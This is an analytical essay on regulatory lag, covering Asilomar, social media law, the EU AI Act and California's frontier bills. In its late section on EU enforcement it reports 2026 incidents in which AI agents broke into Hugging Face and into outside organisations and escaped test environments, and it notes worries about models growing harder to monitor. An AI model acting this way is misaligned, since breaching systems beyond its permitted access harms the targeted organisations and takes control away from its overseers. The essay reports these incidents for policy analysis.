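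Commercial competition tested the rules at once. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at UCSF broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi takes this as a sign that the rules did little to control the technology. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the biotechnology company Biogen, feared delays under Cambridge's ordinance and took some gene cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre.

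Yet Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. An executive explained that "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring cities were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and met 200 suspicious residents and talk of a complete ban. Scheffler concludes that clear local rules helped the industry grow, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had them. The argument is plausible, but Biogen's scientists also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the company may have tolerated the rules more than it was attracted by them.

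### Who set the agenda

The usual account is that scientists put public safety ahead of their careers and earned the public's trust. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, credits the success to the warning having come from the people with the most to gain from continuing the work. Hundreds of millions of experiments later, Berg knew of no documented harm to public health and thought that those who had seen no risk at all had been right. The pause was still reasonable, since nobody could have known this in 1974 and most of the work resumed after Asilomar. The precautions did waste some money, as European governments built a high-risk containment laboratory in Heidelberg that soon became obsolete when the rules were relaxed.

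Asilomar's anniversary in 2025 drew criticism of the meeting. One article, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part, calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic" and argues that its real legacy is the belief that scientists should govern themselves. The historian Susan Wright goes further in *spineless again*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, an advocacy group to which she belongs. She argues that the meeting was held to support a decision already made, that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

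Berg and Singer admit that they deliberately left out ethical and legal questions. They had little time, and they thought it premature to debate uses that were speculative and far off. This is a fair explanation for leaving out the alteration of human embryos, which was decades away, but a poor one for leaving out commerce, because the patent application was already three months old when the meeting opened. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

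The most troubling omission at Asilomar was weapons. The participants could reasonably think that diplomats had dealt with them, because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to come into force, on March 26, 1975, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The NIH's committee was still relying on the treaty in June 1982, when it voted against its own ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons. But when Asilomar took place, the Soviet Union had recently begun a vast secret weapons programme, and according to Cobb the Soviet delegates were part of it. Discussing weapons at the meeting would hardly have stopped the programme, but it might have made the other scientists less confident that the treaty had settled the matter.

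### Whether AI researchers could do the same

Such self-governance is rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including Asilomar and Szilard's attempt at secrecy. Self-governance seemed more likely when the field was small, the risk was salient, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported the effort, and the government looked ready to step in.

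A few companies build the leading AI models, and their senior researchers would fit into the hall at Asilomar. However, AI companies would have to reassure governments that see AI as a contest between the United States and China, whereas the biologists had to reassure colleagues in Zurich who feared losing a scientific race.

AI has no equivalent of the NIH. A biologist who broke its guidelines could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory, and biologists had to publish their work to build a career. The leading AI companies raise their own money and can keep their methods secret. They have made voluntary safety commitments, but no funder has the power to close a project that breaks them. A government could get similar leverage by controlling access to advanced chips, but it would probably need a new law to do this domestically, and Congress never managed to pass one for recombinant DNA.

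The financial stakes differ even more. In 1974 the technique had no practical application, and the signatories were mostly giving up time and scientific credit. Employees of frontier AI companies may stand to lose a fortune in shares. As early as 2004, Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle disputes involving strong economic self-interest. The insulin race suggests that even the original rules were weakest where money could be made.

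The biologists could also divide up their problem. They could name the experiments that worried them, postpone those, and test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory. *Pacing the Frontier* singles out automated AI research but gives no threshold for slowing it and no test for when to resume.

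## Social media: two decades before general rules

Biologists had detailed safety rules for recombinant DNA within five years of the first objection, but social media took far longer. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, and the European Union's general duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023. Britain had such duties by 2025, the year Australia began enforcing a minimum age. The United States still has no comparable national law. For much of that time, American law deliberately left the platforms alone, though people who want early rules for AI often cite social media as the clearest case of governments failing to keep up.

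### Section 230

Two court rulings in the 1990s made it legally safest for American online services not to moderate what their users posted. In 1991, a federal court ruled that CompuServe, which did not review posts, was not liable for a defamatory one it knew nothing about. Four years later, a New York court ruled that Prodigy was legally a publisher because it removed offensive messages, so people could sue it much as they would a newspaper.

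Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its main provision, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. A second provision protects services that remove material in good faith. The section does not shield services from federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Its stated aims include keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

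Congress passed Section 230 to protect a young industry, eight years before Facebook existed, so it can't be an example of regulation lagging behind technology. That reason for the protection is harder to defend after about 2010, when the industry included some of the world's largest companies. Some narrower rules did apply to platforms. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and in 2018 Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. But platforms in the United States had no general duty to reduce harm.

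Europe began with a similar but weaker protection. Under a 2000 directive, a company that hosted illegal content was not liable until it knew about the content, and then it had to act quickly to avoid liability.

### When the duties began

| | First bill or white paper | Law passed | Main duties began | Time since Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 (largest platforms), February 2024 (others) | 19½ years |
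| Britain | April 2019 | October 2023 | March and July 2025 | 21 years |
| Australia (minimum age) | November 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 | Almost 22 years |
| United States | February 2022 | None | None | Almost 23 years so far |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all platforms to give users a way to report illegal content. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess the risks of their services each year, including risks to children and mental health, and reduce those they find. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Europe's regulatory lag was also almost 22 years if it is measured to the first enforcement.

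Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children from material such as encouragement of self-harm. The first duties took effect almost six years after the government's white paper. The government had planned to cover some lawful but harmful content seen by adults, but dropped this in 2022 after objections about free speech. The regulator, Ofcom, then had to write detailed codes.

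Australia chose a simpler rule, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parliament passed the bill about a week after its introduction and gave the public roughly a day to comment, which left little time to examine how the age checks would work. Australia already had an online safety regulator, which had been able to order the removal of cyberbullying aimed at children since 2015.

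Measuring from 2004 is unfair to all four governments, because Facebook was then a student directory. A better starting point for harm to teenagers is September 2021, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. In one internal slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The EU's duties began less than two years after the leak and Britain's three and a half years after it, while the United States still has none after more than five years. Starting from 2021 makes Europe look slightly faster than it was, because psychologists had warned about teenagers and smartphones by 2017, and both the EU and Britain were already drafting laws for other reasons.

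### The Kids Online Safety Act

US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. It would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users who are minors, a legal obligation known as a duty of care. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders did not allow a vote. That December, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said lawmakers had to be sure the bill would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

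On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the act requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms but contains no duty of care. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA again on August 5, when the bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

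The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the House and Senate bills. The House bill's list of harms covers severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs, alcohol and gambling, and financial deception. The Senate bill adds eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and the depression and anxiety related to it, and applies its duty of care to the design of features. Both bills would require platforms to offer safeguards that limit features encouraging compulsive use, but the Senate bill would also require platforms to take reasonable care that those features do not make children ill.

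The House has moved towards the Senate on two other points. States could keep their own stricter laws, and platforms would be responsible for what they should have known about a user's age as well as what they did know. But Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. The last chance in this Congress is the short session between the November election and early January. If the chambers don't agree by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Before this year's votes, Blumenthal was already impatient with speeches and said, "We want a law" (The Washington Times, 2026).

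### Whether social media harms teenagers

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health, and both sides have serious evidence. Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's first years, when the site opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This comparison gives good reason to think Facebook caused the change, but the students were mostly adults, and the site they used had little in common with today's video feeds.

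On the other side, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in America and Britain for *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Because the choice of questions and controls can change the result, they ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. But their measure included television and games as well as social media, and a correlation at one moment can't establish cause.

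These results are closer than they look, because the effect in the study that found harm is below the sceptics' upper limit. If half of a group of students have Facebook and half don't, a gap of 0.085 standard deviations in mental health between the two halves explains about 0.2% of the variation (0.085² ÷ 4).

A small average effect can still matter when almost everyone is exposed. Suppose mental health follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10% of teenagers need treatment. Shifting the whole curve by 0.085 standard deviations raises that share to about 11.6%, or 16,000 more teenagers per million. Whether this justifies a law depends on the law's downsides, including what teenagers would lose by spending less time with their friends online.

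### Why Congress stalled

European, British and Australian legislators had the same disputed evidence, much of it about the same companies. The dispute may help explain why all four governments were slow, but it can't explain why the United States is the only one of the four without a law.

Free-speech law is a better explanation. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of the Communications Decency Act's limits on indecent material, leaving Section 230 in place, and in 2011 it overturned a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. KOSA's opponents argue that platforms facing large fines would remove lawful posts about being gay, or about healthy eating, to be safe. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who takes no position on the bill, told The Record that ideas of what is reasonable could change "from administration to administration". People persuaded by this argument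 will see the House's refusal as a judgement about the bill rather than a delay. The First Amendment does not rule out every such law, since in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages.

Lobbying is difficult to separate from these objections. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade association backed by Meta and Google, is challenging age-verification laws in court. But the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed KOSA, for its own reasons, while Snap, Microsoft and X supported it. The 91 to 3 vote suggests that the industry persuaded few senators. It may not have needed to persuade more, because a few House leaders decide which bills get a vote there.

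Users' attachment to the platforms seems to have mattered less. In March 2024, TikTok urged its users to phone Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, but the House passed the bill 352 to 65 within a week, and President Joe Biden signed it about seven weeks after its introduction. Congress can evidently act quickly against a popular platform when the issue is national security, although President Donald Trump later postponed enforcement repeatedly.

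The companies also control much of the evidence. They know what each teenager saw and for how long, and they can change the feed for some users and compare the results. Outsiders have mostly relied on surveys, volunteers and leaks. Congress could have required the companies to give researchers access to their data without first deciding whether social media was harmful, as the EU did in the Digital Services Act. Senators proposed such a law in 2021, but it did not pass. The lack of access is the strongest reason to call the American record a failure, because it made later decisions harder.

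### Courts as a substitute

For years, Section 230 protected platforms from most lawsuits over harm to users. Plaintiffs have recently had more success arguing that the companies knowingly designed harmful products, as KQED's *Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning as Youth-Addiction Trial Opens* explains. A company chooses its own notifications and autoplay, so a lawsuit over those features need not treat it as the publisher of users' posts. The distinction between design and content is a fine one, because autoplay keeps people watching only if the videos interest them.

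In 2025 the courts issued mostly preliminary rulings. That August, for example, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge to the law continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

In March 2026, juries held technology companies at least partly liable for social media harms for the first time, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state consumer law thousands of times, with penalties totalling $375 million, PBS News reported. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had failed to warn of their platforms' risks and awarded one plaintiff $6 million. Both companies have appealed the Los Angeles verdict. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University,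 told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the awards "might be reduced or wiped away entirely".

Settlements have brought about more change than verdicts. State attorneys general began investigating the industry in 2021, according to the Virginia Attorney General's office, and later sued Meta. A trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and four states went first. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, and the judge signed the agreement the same day, PPC Land (2026) reports. Meta will pay those states between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, and Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida did not join the settlement, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts". Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue.

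The restrictions are more specific than anything in KOSA. Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies. But the settlement binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the limit can open TikTok. Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. CyberInsider reports that the daily limit and night-time block will initially last five years, though they could become stricter if competitors match them. The agreement also creates a research foundation, but Meta will supply data only from users who consent, and heavy users may be less willing to share theirs.

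Getting from the investigation to the settlement took five years, about as long as Britain took to legislate. People also usually can't sue until someone has been hurt.

### How lawmakers use the history

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a May 2023 hearing on AI, at which Sam Altman of OpenAI testified, by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." He argued that Congress now had to act on AI before the risks became real. In July 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn argued against blocking states from regulating AI, partly because Congress had not passed a law like the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

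Other senators draw the opposite lesson from the same period. Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, credits light regulation in the 1990s with America's lead in the internet industry and has recommended the same approach to AI. He has made an exception for children. His committee approved his own chatbot bill on the same day as KOSA. These remarks come from a few prominent senators and don't show how many of their colleagues find the comparison convincing.

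AI companies train their models on data from social media and the wider web, and deliver them through search engines and app stores. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that because Congress never wrote suitable rules for those markets, a law aimed only at a few frontier developers would leave out many of the problems these companies exploit. That is a good case for privacy and competition law, but such laws would do little to keep a very capable AI under human control. Blumenthal's comparison has a similar limit, because by 2021 legislators could point to teenagers who said that social media had harmed them, whereas the worst long-run risks from AI have no victims yet.

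## The European Union's AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

The European Union began regulating AI unusually early. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By comparison, it proposed equivalent rules for social media almost seventeen years after Facebook's launch. But the Commission wrote the 2021 draft with single-purpose programs in mind, such as those that sort CVs. ChatGPT could do thousands of different jobs, so legislators had to add a second set of rules during the negotiations. In 2026 they postponed a large part of the first set.

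| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 19 before |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | 12 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | 26 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 32 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 44 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses begin (originally August 2026) | 60 |
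| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products begin (originally August 2027) | 68 |

Measured from ChatGPT's release, Europe needed 44 months to get enforceable rules for the companies behind such models.

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster under an older law, using EU privacy rules from 2016 to block ChatGPT about four months after its release. Currie and colleagues cite the ban as an example of the pacing problem, but it also supports Easterbrook's view that general laws can handle new technology. The authority only needed evidence that OpenAI was processing personal data, not a definition of a chatbot. But privacy law does little to address the worry that people will lose control of a model.

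### Sorting AI by its use

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of each. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, and assisting in robotic surgery. Companies selling such systems must manage their risks, use data of adequate quality and check that the systems comply with the Act before putting them on the market. Companies offering chatbots mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Everything else, including spam filters and video games, carries no obligations.

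This was a sensible design for the AI of 2021. Facial recognition software can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd. Regulating both uses equally would be wasteful, because the second deserves far more scrutiny even if the code is the same.

The design depends on every system having an intended purpose, but a large language model doesn't have one. Suppose a developer licenses one model to a recruitment company, which uses it to rank applicants, and to a novelist, who uses it to check dialogue. Under the 2021 proposal, the recruitment product would be high-risk, and the company selling it would be responsible for its data and accuracy. But that company can't see the training data or retrain the model. The developer can do both, yet would have had no duties. Legislators could have fixed this by classifying the model itself as high-risk, but then the novelist's writing aid would have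 fallen under rules meant for hiring.

Some dangers also have no connection to any listed use, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. A law organised around uses has no category for a model that breaks out of a test environment.

Verfassungsblog described frontier models as hotly contested in the last weeks of talks on the Act in 2023, with industry lobbying to keep them out of the law. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow their own codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The December compromise made the duties binding but left most of the detail to a code of practice.

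### The chapter on general-purpose models

The result was a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. All their providers must document the model, help the companies that build on it to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source providers escape some of this.)

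Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks they must address, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act therefore covers at least part of the long-run safety question, which the 2021 proposal had left out.

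A model falls into this stricter group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

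The code of practice explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and only three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies don't have to sign, but those that refuse must show that they comply in another way. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. (The 180 signatories that Xinhua mentions joined a different code, on labelling AI content.)

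Signing the code gives a company only limited protection. According to the 2026 regulation that amended the Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws), such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so a company could follow the code and still lose a case. In practice, though, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed a code it had judged adequate.

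### What 10²⁵ operations can and can't catch

Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, by a common rule of thumb, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in 29 days.

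Training computation has advantages as a trigger for regulation. A company knows the figure before anyone uses the model, has to pay for every operation, and can't easily lower the figure by teaching the model to do badly on a test. A computation threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs that large. California's frontier law sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

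Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods weaken the link. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters to process each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, though Meta had used more than eleven times as much computation to train its model. Of the two, the Act presumes systemic risk only for Llama 3.1.

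This gets worse with time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched with 10²⁵ in 2026 and half that in 2027. The presumption would no longer apply to the 2027 model, even though it was just as capable. To keep catching models of that ability, the Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold. But falling chip prices also bring more ordinary models above 10²⁵, so to cover only the frontier, the Commission would have to raise it. The Act's definition favours raising it, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. That suits a regulator with few staff, but the existence of better models in 2028 would not make a model that was dangerous in 2025 any safer.

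Computation at the time of use causes a different problem, because the Act's threshold counts the operations used to train a model, including training it to reason well, but not those used to run it. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter used, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many, and will often solve harder problems. A user can also run many copies and keep the best result. Two customers can therefore get quite different abilities from what the Act treats as a single model.

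### What can change without a new law

The Commission can fix some of this by itself. It can use delegated acts to move the threshold, add other indicators of systemic risk and update the documents that providers must supply. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can then object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's guidelines are even easier to change. They currently suggest, for instance, that a model that can generate text counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than about 10²³ operations.

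The Commission has less freedom over high-risk uses. According to Verfassungsblog, Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas to the high-risk list, while the Commission had asked only for power over particular uses within each area. The final Act took the narrower option, so the Commission can add a new use of AI in education or policing, but it would need a new law to add an area that isn't on the list.

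Legislators also have to pass a new law to change the bans, the basic duties or the starting dates. When apps that create fake nude images of real people became common, Parliament and the Council had to amend the Act to ban them, because the Commission could not add them to the banned practices itself. The ban began on December 2, 2026.

These arrangements suit long-run safety fairly well because the Commission can change which models the strict duties cover, and the duties are probably broad enough to apply to unforeseen dangers.

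### The missing standards

The high-risk rules are late because of technical standards, not ChatGPT. The Act requires things like an appropriate level of accuracy, and the standards are meant to specify what that means for, say, a program that reads X-rays. Once the EU has formally published such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply, and a regulator has to show what is wrong. Without one, each company must work out for itself what the Act requires and hope that the authorities agree.

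European standards bodies write these documents. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The early request probably helped less than it should have, because negotiators were still changing the requirements seven months later.

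Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would supervise the rules. This was a less familiar kind of regulatory lag, in which the law was in force but companies and officials lacked what they needed to apply it. The same delay would have affected the rules for CV-sorting programs even without ChatGPT.

The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models and instead points companies to the code of practice. This has let it act sooner, but the code gives weaker legal protection than standards would.

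### What the digital omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The delay would cover uses such as CV screening, exam marking and loan assessment (Euronews, 2025). According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, the Commission originally planned to start the rules once the standards were ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest for most uses. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

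The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. A deal on the amendment was expected in April, but a disagreement over AI in regulated products delayed it, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now come under the rules on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows on August 2, 2028, a year late. The omnibus made several smaller changes too:

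- Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Machinery moved out of the Act's main regime and will get equivalent requirements under its own safety law.
- Providers whose AI systems already generated images, text or other content before August 2026 got four extra months to mark it as artificial.
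- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, gained sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The delay will have effects beyond the new start dates, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version for years. Under the old timetable, it would have needed to launch the program by August 2026 to qualify for this exemption. The omnibus thus extends the exemption to products launched during the additional sixteen months, although many will lose it quickly because AI products change so often. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August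 2030 in any case.

### A correction or a retreat

The official reason for the delay is that the rules were not ready to use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than legislators had expected to late standards and late national authorities. This explanation is credible, because the standards bodies had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed a delay. Enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have required companies to comply before the standards were finished. The EU also added a new ban and gave the AI Office more power, which would be unlikely if its aim were deregulation.

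Those who see the delay as a retreat can point to the events that preceded it. In February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The Commission proposed the delay less than three months later.

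Pressure from European industry explains which rules were delayed better than American pressure does. The delay mainly helps the banks, manufacturers and software companies that sell or use high-risk systems, many of them European. The companies that Washington most wanted to protect, such as OpenAI and Google, are mainly affected by the chapter on general-purpose models, which went ahead on time. Industry pressure is also compatible with the official explanation, since the missing standards gave the Commission a good reason to grant what companies were already asking for.

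Some critics wanted the EU to ease the Act further. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes. On this view, the EU has only delayed the same excessive requirements, which companies will still face in 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the rules take effect, the delay will look like a correction. A second postponement would be much harder to defend, especially since, under the omnibus, the Commission is supposed to have the standards and guidance ready in time to avoid one.

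### Enforcement in late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

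The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They have to check the work of several companies that each employ thousands. The omnibus directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, but it doesn't specify a number or set aside any money.

The office still started quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on August 24 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the office very cooperative before August and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers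 and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

The summer's accidents were the first serious test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

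By November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had announced no fines or restrictions. An open letter from three European organisations, backed by Stuart Russell among others, urged it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much computation they used. The 10²⁵ presumption is based on that number, so an office that can't check it has to trust the companies to say which rules apply to them.

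There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape during company testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest its reach. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so a company might argue that an unreleased model can attack someone else's computers without coming under the Act. The argument would be weaker for a model already on sale in Europe, but the Commission has declined to say which versions were available there, according to Cornelißen.

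This may matter more for long-run safety than the threshold does. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about AI systems doing AI research, and companies are likely to use their newest models for that before they sell them. If the exemption covers such work, the Act would not apply at the stage when those employees most fear losing control. The Commission could not change that with a delegated act, so it would need a favourable court ruling or another amendment.

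## California's frontier AI laws and the dispute among scientists

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied before a company began training a model, whereas the EU's AI Act may not apply until the model goes on the market. Famous AI researchers campaigned on both sides of the bill. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. A year later to the day, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener.

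### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. No known model was that large in August 2024, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024).

Before training such a model, a company would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down, and a written plan for testing it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the company would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a poorly supervised model that would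 be serious crimes if a person committed them. The company could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

Liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Suppose a criminal used a model to attack a power grid and caused $600 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue the developer, but would have to show that it had broken the law, for example by skipping tests. A developer that had tested thoroughly and followed a plan as good as its rivals' would have had a strong defence. A developer that lost could be fined up to $20 million if the computing power for training had cost $200 million, and could also owe damages.

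### Scientists for and against

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill and LeCun opposed it.

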